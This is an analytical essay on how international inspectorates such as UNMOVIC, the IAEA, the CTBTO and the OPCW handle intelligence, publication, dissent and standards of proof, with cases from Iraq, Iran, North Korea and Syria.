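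In March a UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim concluded that Iraq had lost most of its banned weapons but that inspections were still necessary. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was hardly hostile to inspectors, yet it advised UNSCOM to use UN employees wherever possible. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* connects this advice with the spying reports. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, the commission that would return to Iraq in 2002. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* records Ekeus's complaint to the Inquiry that the Council had dissolved "arguably [the] most successful inspection regime in disarmament history". Ekeus had reason to praise UNSCOM, having led it for most of its existence, but his claim is not unreasonable.

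### What UNMOVIC changed

The United Nations (2000) published UNMOVIC's organisational plan before the commission began inspections. Under the plan, most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. UNMOVIC would train outside specialists for inspections and give them UN contracts, and its own technical division would install and maintain its equipment. A small share of Iraq's oil export revenue funded UNMOVIC, according to its *Basic facts*, so the governments that supplied intelligence did not also pay the inspectors.

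At UNMOVIC, only the chairman, Hans Blix, and a single office would receive intelligence from governments. The office's head would assess it critically and share sensitive items only with Blix and the people Blix chose. This is a published precedent for having one named official receive every tip. The plan also required that "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only". Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that UNMOVIC would give suppliers nothing in return, and that he would throw out anyone he found working for another agency. He did allow staff to tell suppliers what kind of information they wanted. This was sensible, but a secret service that is asked about a particular factory learns what interests the inspectors.

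Independence somewhat reduced UNMOVIC's reach. The plan does not mention intercepting communications, so UNMOVIC apparently gave up the method that had let UNSCOM listen to Iraqis hiding equipment. Suppliers who received nothing in return had less reason to help, and in June 2000 Blix still had no intelligence data, partly because he wanted to hire his own expert first. By April 2000, about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. Most left after the Baghdad operation collapsed, so the reforms were not the main cause, but those who remained had to compete for the new posts. Some governments wanted to replace everyone, but Blix refused and kept some people who knew Iraq's programmes.

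It is hard to know how much this loss of reach mattered. The tips governments gave UNMOVIC rarely led to anything, but Iraq no longer had the weapons they described. Nobody has tested UNMOVIC's rules against a state with a large hidden programme. Blix still considered defectors and intelligence agencies necessary to inspections in a closed society like Iraq, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

### Looking only where suppliers point

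UNMOVIC inspected only one country. The IAEA covers most of the world, so its suppliers can influence which states it examines most closely, even if they never send a false tip.

Suppose there are ten states, each with a 10% chance of hiding a nuclear site. The suppliers distrust five of them and would find a hidden site there 60% of the time. The other five are their friends, where they would find and report one only 10% of the time. On average each group has half a hidden site, so the expected number of discoveries is:

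distrusted states: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
friendly states: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

About 86% of the discoveries would be in the distrusted states, even though both groups cheat equally often. If the inspectorate used these discoveries to decide where to look, it would watch the distrusted states even more closely, and the imbalance would grow.

Russia made a version of this complaint about the State-Level Concept, under which the IAEA judges each country as a whole. Russian diplomats described the Agency's "information-driven" safeguards as "intelligence-driven". Hibbs reports that Russia wanted to be sure bad information would not give the United States and its allies a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had interests. Russia had also disliked the Agency's handling of information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. In 2012 Russia argued that member states should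 formally approve the Agency's plans. Late that year Iran's ambassador also used the term "intelligence-driven" and accused Western countries of wanting unrestricted access to the national security secrets of developing countries.

In September 2012, member states had already asked Yukiya Amano, the Director General, to explain the changes to the Board the following year. Amano maintained that there was "basic support" for them, though he acknowledged that states were asking how far the Agency should go. The changes had practical reasons behind them. Several states had concealed nuclear work from inspectors, and governments would not increase the Agency's budget to match the growth of nuclear activity worldwide, so the Agency had to choose where to concentrate its effort. Most of the outside information it used was also public, and it had developed a system for evaluating and protecting the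 rest.

These are good reasons to use outside information, but they do not answer the complaint about selectivity. Russia was protecting its own interests, and a secret service's bias does not make its discoveries false. American intelligence was right about the secret Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow that it revealed in 2009. The problem is the plants that no supplier wants to reveal. The Agency could limit this problem by setting aside part of its effort for checks that do not depend on tips, such as buying satellite images of every state with significant nuclear activity. It could also publish how many tips it received each year, how many governments sent them and how many states they concerned, without naming anyone, so that members would know if two governments had sent nearly all of them.

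### The graph leaked in 2012

In late November 2012 the Associated Press published an Iranian document with calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield, including a graph. The news agency attributed the leak to officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme, who wanted to strengthen the case for stopping it. Hibbs heard speculation in Vienna that disgruntled Israeli or Western officials had leaked it in the hope of preventing negotiations with Iran, but nobody established who was responsible.

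Hibbs concluded from his conversations that the IAEA had probably seen the document already and that its staff had debated whether it was genuine. Amano would neither confirm nor deny that the Agency knew of it. Hibbs thought Amano was right to refuse, but the refusal meant that if Agency staff had found a flaw in the document, they could not say so without revealing that they had it. Readers could easily assume that the Agency took the document seriously, and the leakers did not have to correct them.

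Originator control stops an inspectorate from passing on a supplier's document, but the supplier can still publish it whenever it likes. In return for accepting this control, a chartered body could ask suppliers to agree that it may publish its own assessment of any shared material they release or let others release. Suppliers might then be less willing to leak material that inspectors doubted. The rule would fail if the leaker stayed anonymous and the supplier denied responsibility. The body could avoid that dispute by applying the rule no matter who published the material, but innocent suppliers would find this harder to accept.

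### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. The attacks lasted until 24 June and hit several nuclear sites.

Preparations for the attacks had begun before the vote, so the vote cannot have started them. On 11 June President Trump announced that American personnel were leaving parts of the Middle East because it could become dangerous. Iran International's *Trump moots possible Israeli strike on Iran, regional conflagration* (2025) also relays an NBC report that Israel had considered an attack more seriously as Washington moved closer to a deal with Iran that Israel found unacceptable. Some critics treat the Agency's work as the basis for the attacks. TRT World Research Centre's *The Watchdog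 on a Leash*, an opinion piece from the research arm of a Turkish broadcaster, argues that the attackers publicly justified them with IAEA reports, but a justification isn't necessarily a cause. The public evidence does not settle whether the vote affected the timing of the attack or made it easier to defend.

#### The allegations about Grossi

Also on 12 June, Iranian media published images of what they described as stolen Israeli documents. They claimed the documents proved that Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, had coordinated closely with Israel and carried out its orders. The images included emails in Hebrew and a letter from Israel's ambassador to the IAEA asking Grossi for a meeting.

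Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at an Iranian human rights group, doubted that the documents were genuine. They were screenshots, which lack the data needed to check when someone created a file, and their page numbers were in Persian-Arabic script. Some of the emails involved an academic's university account, and Iranian hackers had broken into accounts of that kind before.

Even if the letter is genuine, it is very weak evidence that Grossi later took orders from Israel. It dates from 2016, before he ran the Agency, and ambassadors routinely ask for meetings, so a request like this would be about as likely either way. Israel's archive of Iranian files also came from a theft, but it helped lead inspectors to places where they could take samples. Iran's documents offered nothing comparable to test. They do not prove that Grossi is impartial, but nothing in them justifies treating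 the Board's finding as Israel's work.

#### Inspections after the attacks

The IAEA first halted inspections in Iran, with Iran's agreement, because the fighting made them unsafe, and by the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran then proposed to consider inspections of undamaged sites case by case and to negotiate separately over damaged ones. Grossi replied that the safeguards agreement could not be suspended, but he offered to adapt inspections to Iran's security concerns. In August inspectors returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

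War broke out again on 28 February 2026, bringing new attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The Agency stopped all its field work in Iran. In an IAEA statement (2026), Grossi told the Board that the Agency had returned to Bushehr around the beginning of June, but by then it had lost track of the uranium at the sites bombed in 2025.

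*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Bushehr was still the only site inspected in the latest quarter. Iran's deputy foreign minister had ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The Agency's estimate of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% dates from 13 June 2025. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this estimate does not measure Iran's current stock, and that the Agency's inability to check is not evidence that Iran has diverted the material.

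The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents access. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replies that blaming Iran confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. He is right that the attacks drove the inspectors out, but they do not fully explain why inspectors still could not visit undamaged sites other than Bushehr. Keeping them out of those sites was also Iran's decision, made under a continuing threat of attack.

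### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

A state with no banned weapons may still fear inspections, because an inspection that confirms a military base holds none can also reveal how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state monitors another that might secretly arm. A deal must give the monitoring state enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that it would do better by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal.

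Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the minimum level of monitoring satisfies:

[s + t(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, t is the chance that monitors detect an attempt in that period, and R is the reward for keeping the deal. G is the gain from the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The cheat loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because its weapons then become known, or if the programme fails and the monitors detect the attempt.

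Suppose R is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitors must detect at least 39% of attempts. If the chance is 20%, they must detect about 94%. Suppose also that any access that lets monitors detect more than 60% of attempts would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. A deal is then possible in the first case, with detection between 39% and 60%, but impossible in the second.

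Inspectors need more access to detect activities that are small, quick and similar to civilian work. Plutonium and enriched uranium are made in a few large plants, but a state could turn the material into a weapon at any of many military bases and disguise the work as conventional explosives testing. States will accept less access to sites where they also keep other secrets. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe (2023), develops this argument for technologies with both civilian and military uses, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies it to AI.

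Intelligence alone can sometimes provide the minimum verification a treaty needs. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted those inspections because they might have exposed its military weaknesses.

Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq, arguing that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he thought the United States would use them to overthrow him, not because he still had weapons. The interception operations make this fear look reasonable. Blix called it "valid", according to the IAEA Bulletin (2004), because inspectors might tell foreign intelligence agencies about conventional weapons that could later become targets. But fear cannot explain all the obstruction. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until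 Saddam's son-in-law defected. Blix also suspected that Iraq left its neighbours unsure whether it had weapons, as an easy way to deter them.

### What a public charter can change

In the model, one state monitors another directly. A chartered inspectorate can stand between them, see what it needs to see and pass on only its conclusion. In principle this allows more access without giving a rival more secrets. How well it works depends on how the secrets might escape:

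| How inspections could help a rival | What a charter can require | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors report to their own governments | Independent pay and contracts, and dismissal for divided loyalty | They can still talk after they leave |
| Equipment collects more than it should | The inspectorate owns and installs it, and the host may examine it | Both may miss a hidden function |
| Reports describe sensitive places | Conclusions without layouts or security details | Governments still need some facts to judge the case |
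| A rival attacks an inspected site | A ban on such attacks | The inspectorate cannot enforce it |

The United States misused UNSCOM despite its public mandate, which needed rules on staff and equipment like those UNMOVIC later adopted. But UNMOVIC's rules did not clearly reassure Iraq, which kept inspectors out until November 2002 and, by Blix's account, became much more cooperative as American troops gathered nearby. Military pressure probably did more than the charter to get inspectors into Iraq.

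Iran is a harder test, because the IAEA already had permanent staff and confidentiality rules. In May 2025 two inspectors accidentally took some pages describing the interior of Fordow back to Vienna. The Agency apologised, returned the pages within two weeks and insisted that they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Attackers struck Fordow the following month. There is no evidence that the pages helped the attackers, who had known where the plant was for years. Even so, a mistake that would be minor in most countries looked more serious to one whose plants had just been bombed, and Iran later cited it when withdrawing its approval of both inspectors.

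Publishing more could make the problem worse. Supporters of chartered bodies want detailed public findings, but potential attackers can read those details as well. The United States also receives the IAEA's confidential reports because it sits on the Agency's Board. The Agency can withhold floor plans, but it could hardly ask the Board to judge a uranium stockpile without reporting its size.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger comes from a state that might exploit what the inspectors find, and a charter that binds the inspectors does not bind that state. The IAEA's members had already declared in resolutions that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates international law and the Agency's Statute, but this did not protect Iran's sites. A promise not to attack would have to come from Israel and the United States, and Iran would have to believe it.

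The enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 illustrates the difficulty. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attack prevented the visit, and the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Revealing the location would help the Agency do its job, but it might also give an attacker a target. Iran would also have reason to stay silent if it had moved uranium there to make a bomb.

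## Publishing the analysis and hearing the accused state

If inspectors find out where Iran built the plant at Isfahan, they will have to decide who else should know. An inspectorate can make such decisions easier by disclosing different details to different readers. The accused state already knows the layout of its own factory, so inspectors risk little by including it in the report they give that state. They cannot give it anything that would identify an informant, although they might trust another government with the informant's name.

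An open analysis function is a technical staff that publishes its reasoning along with its conclusions. It would release its data, or a summary of any sensitive data, and explain its method in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the work. It would also state how confident it was in each conclusion and print any serious disagreement among its staff. One reasonable division of the material would be:

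| Material | The public | The accused state |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | Findings and error ranges | Full results and a share of each sample |
| Confidence and dissent | Yes | Yes |
| Layout and security of a site | No | Yes |
| Weapon drawings | A general description | Whatever would not help it build a weapon |
| Details that would identify a source | No | No |

A state accused on the basis of weapon drawings needs to see them to answer the charge. But if the charge is false, the state may never have had the drawings, and inspectors who showed them would be giving it a bomb design.

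The IAEA could not adopt all of this under its present agreements. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) points out that safeguards agreements forbid the Agency to publish what it learns under them or pass it to any state, organisation or person. The standard text makes exceptions for information the Board needs and for summaries that the states concerned agree to publish.

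### The test-ban network

The test-ban organisation comes closest to open analysis. Its full monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, according to *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The stations detect ground vibrations, ocean sound, low-frequency waves in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network already operates, although the treaty is not in force. By September 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, but the 178 included only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force (CTBTO, 2025).

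All the stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Computers there produce a first list of events within hours, and analysts then correct it and issue a reviewed bulletin. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that every member state has a right to the raw recordings as well as the bulletins, and that each makes its own final judgement about a suspicious event. The treaty's protocol, reprinted in CTBTO (2023), also lets a state have the Centre screen events by criteria the state chooses. This is useful to governments that have few seismologists.

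North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. On the day of the last and largest, 3 September 2017, the organisation's head issued a statement about an "unusual seismic event", in the words of the title that Findlay cites. He left it to governments to call the event a nuclear test. They also made their own estimates of its size. Seismologists convert magnitude to explosive yield with a formula whose constants depend on the rock and the depth. One version for hard rock is:

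magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

South Korea measured a magnitude of 5.7 and estimated the yield at about 50 kilotons. Japan used the international network's magnitude of 6.1 and estimated 160 kilotons. The formula gives 46 and 158 kilotons for these magnitudes, so the difference in magnitude is enough to explain why two friendly governments disagreed by a factor of three. Anyone with the recordings can check the magnitude, and a critic can also question the constants. For example, changing the formula's constant of 4.45 by 0.2 nearly doubles or halves the yield.

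Seismic records can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear. The best evidence for that is radioactive gas. A station in Japan detected radioactive xenon 55 days after North Korea's test in February 2013, but the network found none after the 2009 test. Chalmers and Wingo quote a British view that no remote method can settle such a case beyond doubt, so governments may still need an on-site inspection. Governments can also add their own evidence, and *Putting the CTBT into Practice* mentions national seismic networks and satellite images, including public ones.

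North Korea announced all six of its nuclear tests, so the network has never had to convince sceptics that a state was lying about a large explosion. A harder dispute arose in May 2019, when the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency claimed that Russia was probably breaking its promise not to conduct any nuclear explosions, however small. The network had reported nothing unusual, but this was weak evidence of innocence. According to a US National Academies estimate that Chalmers and Wingo cite, a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive to have a 90% chance of evading the seismic stations. Russia could have stayed far below that. The American agency did not publish its evidence, so other governments had to decide whether to believe its claim.

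#### Twenty years of rehearsal

Governments trust the Data Centre's methods largely because their own scientists developed them. In July 1976, twenty years before the treaty, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with specialists from both sides of the Cold War, to study how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. The group held its thirty-second session under the Swedish seismologist Ola Dahlman (Conference on Disarmament, 1991).

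The Group ran three large technical tests, listed in the timeline in *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). In 1984 the participating countries exchanged measurements that their own analysts had taken from seismic records. In 1991 they exchanged the recordings themselves, through four experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The 1995 test used a single prototype centre in the United States. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1994) described the plan for it as an unprecedented global effort to test rapid collection and distribution of data under realistic conditions.

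Some of the people behind the 1995 test then built the permanent system. Svein Mykkeltveit, who helped plan the test, worked on verification at the test-ban organisation's Preparatory Commission from 1997 to 2019, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute.

Because of this history, governments had agreed on how to locate and measure an event before they knew whom the results would embarrass. The IAEA, by contrast, worked out how to judge intelligence documents during the dispute about the Iranian papers. But seismologists could also test their methods thousands of times on earthquakes and mining blasts, which happen every day and which nobody wanted to hide. Inspectors who look for secret enrichment plants have only a handful of known examples.

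Good shared data do not guarantee agreement. Dahlman later chaired the expert group behind GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), which found that states often differ in how they read a treaty or weigh the same evidence. Alliances and the international situation also affect their judgement. The Data Centre's openness makes it harder to lie about the evidence, but a government can still decline to draw the obvious conclusion.

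### Attributing chemical attacks

Locating an explosion usually identifies the state responsible, except perhaps in international waters. Investigators of the chemical attacks in Syria's civil war had a harder job, because government forces and armed groups often operated a few kilometres apart. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in 2014, could report whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council therefore created the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible.

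The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for two attacks with sulfur mustard. In October 2017 it also concluded that the government was responsible for the sarin that had killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia, Syria's ally, had vetoed an extension of the Mechanism's mandate two days before that report. It vetoed two more drafts in November, and the mandate expired. Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. This was true and weakened the evidence, but the investigators had other reasons for their conclusion, including the chemistry of the sarin. The vetoes did not address those reasons, and they meant that nobody would investigate the next attack under the Council's authority.

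Western governments then moved the work to a body where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special session of the conference of OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which issued its first report in April 2020. The Team publishes long reports that explain its sources, its reasoning and the alternative explanations it considered. It decides whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe a person or group was responsible, and stresses that it is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. Syria refused to deal with the Team and so never used its chance to reply. Russia argued that the conference had no right to create the Team.

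#### Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that government forces were about to retake. The United States, Britain and France blamed the government and bombed three Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene. In its final report, in March 2019, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission concluded that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The Mission had found two yellow gas cylinders at two apartment buildings and judged the damage consistent with cylinders falling from the air. Its mandate did not allow it to say who had dropped them.

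Two months later an academic group critical of Western policy on Syria published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had been in Syria during the investigation. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. If so, the rebels, who controlled the town, might have staged the attack. In November 2019 WikiLeaks published a June 2018 e-mail in which another inspector, later identified as Brendan Whelan, complained that managers' edits to a draft misrepresented the facts. He argued that the chlorine compounds in the samples could have come from an ordinary product such as household bleach. Another leaked document described a meeting at which toxicologists doubted that the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine exposure.

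The OPCW responded in February 2020 with an inquiry into the leaks. Its investigators concluded that Henderson had assisted the Mission but was not a member of it, and that he had written his assessment without authorisation or full information. Whelan had belonged to the Mission but left the organisation before most of the analysis took place. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, refused to call them whistle-blowers and described them as people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Both men disputed this account. The OPCW pointed out that three outside experts had analysed the cylinders for the Mission, but it did not answer Henderson's calculations point by point.

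In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people it could name. It considered and rejected the theory that someone had staged the attack. The Team's finding is stronger evidence than the leaked papers, because it drew on several more years of analysis and addressed the main objection. The inspectors' conclusion about Douma was probably right, but the OPCW handled their disagreement badly. An inquiry into confidentiality could not settle the engineering dispute, and readers learned of the disagreement from people who wanted to discredit the organisation.

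Publishing dissent from the beginning would have avoided some of this damage. The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 included the Energy Department's dissent about Iraq's aluminium tubes, and the dissent proved correct. An inspectorate could print a dissent in an annex with the majority's reply. A sensible rule would let anyone write one who worked on the case and has since had access to the whole file, which would avoid arguments about whether someone formally belonged to the team. A state accused of a serious violation would quote the dissent, but it would also quote a leaked one, which readers would see without the majority's reply.

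### Standards of proof

Inspectorates use different standards of proof, and readers can easily mistake a cautious finding for a firm one. The Joint Investigative Mechanism graded its evidence as sufficient, substantial or overwhelming, and needed at least "sufficient" evidence to name a perpetrator. The OPCW's teams use "reasonable grounds", as UN commissions of inquiry commonly do. Judges at the International Criminal Court can issue an arrest warrant on reasonable grounds but need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The IAEA's Board may act if inspectors are "not able to verify" that a state has not diverted nuclear material.

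None of these phrases comes with a percentage. Lawyers disagree about whether "reasonable grounds" requires more than an even chance, so a reader cannot tell whether the OPCW considers Syrian responsibility for Douma 55% likely or 99%. A published estimate would be more informative, although staff could defend only a broad range.

The right standard depends on what a mistake would cost. Let F be the harm from acting against an innocent state and M the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. If p is the probability of guilt, acting does less expected harm than waiting when:

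p > F ÷ (F + M)

| Decision | Assumed ratio of F to M | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking to visit a building | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Formally finding a violation | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Imposing heavy sanctions | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Bombing the building | 19 to 1 | 95% |

The ratios are only illustrative, and governments would argue about them. But the formula shows why reasonable grounds to suspect a state can justify a visit and still be far too weak to justify an air strike. It also shows how governments can misuse an inspectorate's conclusions, by citing a finding that met a low standard of proof to support an action that needs a high one. An inspectorate cannot prevent this, but it can make it harder by stating the standard next to the conclusion.

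### Sanctions panels

When the Security Council imposes sanctions, it usually creates a committee to supervise them, and a small panel of experts collects evidence for the committee. *Tools for Compliance and Enforcement from Beyond WMD Regimes* (Revill, Katz and colleagues, 2021) calls such panels the "eyes and ears on the ground".

The panel on North Korea began work in 2009 and later had eight members, including one from each of the five permanent members of the Council. It used ship-tracking data, satellite pictures, company records and information from governments. It also wrote to the companies and states it suspected and often printed their replies, along with photographs and documents, in long annexes. The annexes gave readers a lot to check and gave the accused, including private firms that would have no seat at an IAEA Board meeting, a working right of reply.

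However, the panel needed governments' permission to publish. In 2018 its experts altered a report after Russia objected to passages about Russian involvement in sanctions violations. The United States accused Russia of pressuring the experts and blocked publication of the altered version.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to have an expiry date, but it also had a more immediate reason to end the panel's work. The experts were examining evidence that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for use in Ukraine. The mandate ended that April, which left the sanctions in force but nobody checking compliance on the Council's behalf.

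In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the old panel. The members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Team's first report, in May 2025, concerned military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia cannot veto the Team or demand changes to its reports, and the members can readily combine their intelligence. But the other ten members are all allies or close partners of the United States. The old panel's conclusions carried weight partly because a Russian and a Chinese expert had worked on them, and the Team has no such experts. It can make up for this only by publishing evidence that a sceptic can check without trusting the Team. It would also gain credibility by reporting violations by companies in its own members' territory.

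The cases of Syria and North Korea suggest that a verifier should not need regular renewal by the Security Council, at least if a permanent member or its ally might be suspected. The OPCW's team survived because it was created by a conference of all the members, where a two-thirds majority was enough. Another advantage of a standing treaty body over a coalition is that the accused state has usually agreed to its existence.

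### France's satellite agency

In May 1978 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency to the UN General Assembly. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's missile bases from orbit, while almost every other country had to rely on what those two chose to reveal. The agency would give all states a common source of satellite pictures and could use them to check arms control agreements and monitor crises.

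A group of government experts studied the plan for the UN and reported in 1981. They suggested building the agency in three stages:

- a centre where international staff would interpret pictures supplied by states;
- ground stations that would receive data directly from states' satellites;
- satellites that the agency would own.

The experts found the plan technically feasible and consistent with international law. They estimated that even the complete system would cost well under 1% of the world's annual arms spending.

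The plan failed because both superpowers opposed it. They had the satellites that the agency would depend on in its early years, and they had little to gain from sharing them. The agency would also have ended their near-monopoly on satellite pictures, though they were less likely to emphasise this reason. The United States argued that the agency would be expensive and that members would quarrel over what the pictures showed. The second objection was fair, because photographs need much more interpretation than a seismic magnitude, and Soviet and American analysts in the same agency might have agreed on very little. But publishing the pictures with rival interpretations would still have left other governments better informed.

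Europe did build a smaller version of the French plan. The Western European Union, a defence organisation, opened a satellite centre in Spain in the early 1990s, and the European Union later took it over. Commercial companies now sell images that would have been among the superpowers' closest secrets in 1978. The first stage of the French plan, a centre for interpreting pictures, would therefore no longer need a superpower's permission. It would still need governments willing to fund it and a way to stop companies from withholding images when their own governments ask them to.

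### Making accusers speak openly

In a December 2015 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, the former IAEA officials who criticised the Agency's handling of intelligence, proposed that it borrow from the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties. Arms Control Law's *Rauf and Kelley on the PMD Report and the IAEA Intel Problem* (2015) reproduces their conclusions at length, including the part that Jenkins summarised.

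They say a government usually passes intelligence to the Agency by giving documents or files to a special assistant to the Director General or to the head of safeguards, or by holding a closed briefing at its embassy. There is no established procedure for then sharing the information with the accused state or the Board. To their knowledge, the Secretariat had never repeated what it did in 1993, when the United States let it show the Board classified pictures of North Korea.

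Under Rauf and Kelley's proposal, the accusing state would give its information to the Director General, who would share it with the Board. The Board would meet to hear the accuser's case and the accused state's defence. Its members would then decide what to do, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a vote. Rauf and Kelley point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a somewhat similar procedure for disputes.

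Some governments had already asked for something like this. In March 2013 Iran complained to the Board that nobody was accountable when an allegation proved baseless, and suggested following the chemical treaty, under which a state must formally request a challenge inspection. In October 2014 Russia's governor, Grigory Berdennikov, went further. According to Jenkins, he wanted the Secretariat to disclose the source of any information it had not gathered through its own inspections and to defend that information's credibility before the Board, and he wanted accused states to have a right to defend themselves publicly. Iran and Russia both had interests at stake, but an innocent state would want the same rights.

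The proposal has less practical experience behind it than Arms Control Law suggests in calling it "eminently workable" and arguing that similar organisations already use it. No state is known to have requested a chemical challenge inspection, and the test-ban treaty's council does not exist yet. The borrowed procedures would also end in a vote on whether to inspect a site, whereas in Iran's case the Board had to decide whether to believe a thousand pages of documents. A debate among ambassadors would probably not have helped it decide whether the green salt drawings were genuine.

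#### The risk of silence

A more serious objection is that states would stop coming forward, because presenting evidence in front of the accused reveals it to them. Under the inequality used earlier for Carnegie and Carson's argument, a state shares intelligence if r × b exceeds p × c. An open hearing can raise r to 1, because the audience sees the evidence, but it also makes exposure certain, so p is 1. A state will then come forward only if the benefit of being believed (b) exceeds the damage to its sources (c). If the damage is five times the benefit, a state could still gain from sharing confidentially, but not from accusing openly.

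The rule would deter both true and false tips. Suppose the IAEA receives 20 confidential tips a year, of which ten are true. If an open procedure deterred eight of the ten false tips and six of the ten true ones, the Agency would receive six tips, four of them true. The share of true tips would rise from half to two-thirds, but inspectors would hear about four real sites instead of ten. The neighbours of a state secretly building a bomb would object to that exchange, even if an accused government might like it.

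Open procedures may not deter the worst accusations. In 1997 Cuba formally accused the United States of releasing crop-eating insects over the island from an aircraft, and the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did not agree on a conclusion. In 2022 Russia used the same treaty to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories. When Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation, only China joined it in voting yes. An accuser with no secret source to protect has little to lose from speaking openly. Chalmers and Wingo, who study both cases, warn that formal procedures are very public and that states can misuse them if they have not agreed in advance how to use them. They think governments can often build confidence more easily in private.

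Even if a state shares evidence from its own satellites or sensors, others might not understand or trust it. During the test-ban negotiations, some governments tried unsuccessfully to bar such evidence from inspection requests altogether.

#### Separating leads from evidence

An inspectorate can avoid much of the conflict by applying different rules to leads and findings. Inspectors could use a confidential tip to choose which building to inspect. But before the staff asked the governing body to find a state in violation, the tip's supplier would have to release enough of the material for that state to answer it. If the supplier refused, the staff would leave the material out of the case and rely on what they had confirmed themselves.

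This rule would have made little difference to the North Korean case, which rested on the inspectors' own samples and on pictures that the United States agreed to show. It would also have left most of the case against Syria intact, since the inspectors had found uranium and Syria had refused them access. It would have mattered much more with Iran. Most of the IAEA's 2011 annex drew on papers that Iran could not properly examine, so the Agency would have had to publish a far thinner document or persuade the suppliers to release more. Whether that would have been a loss depends on how far one trusts the papers, which later evidence has tended to support.

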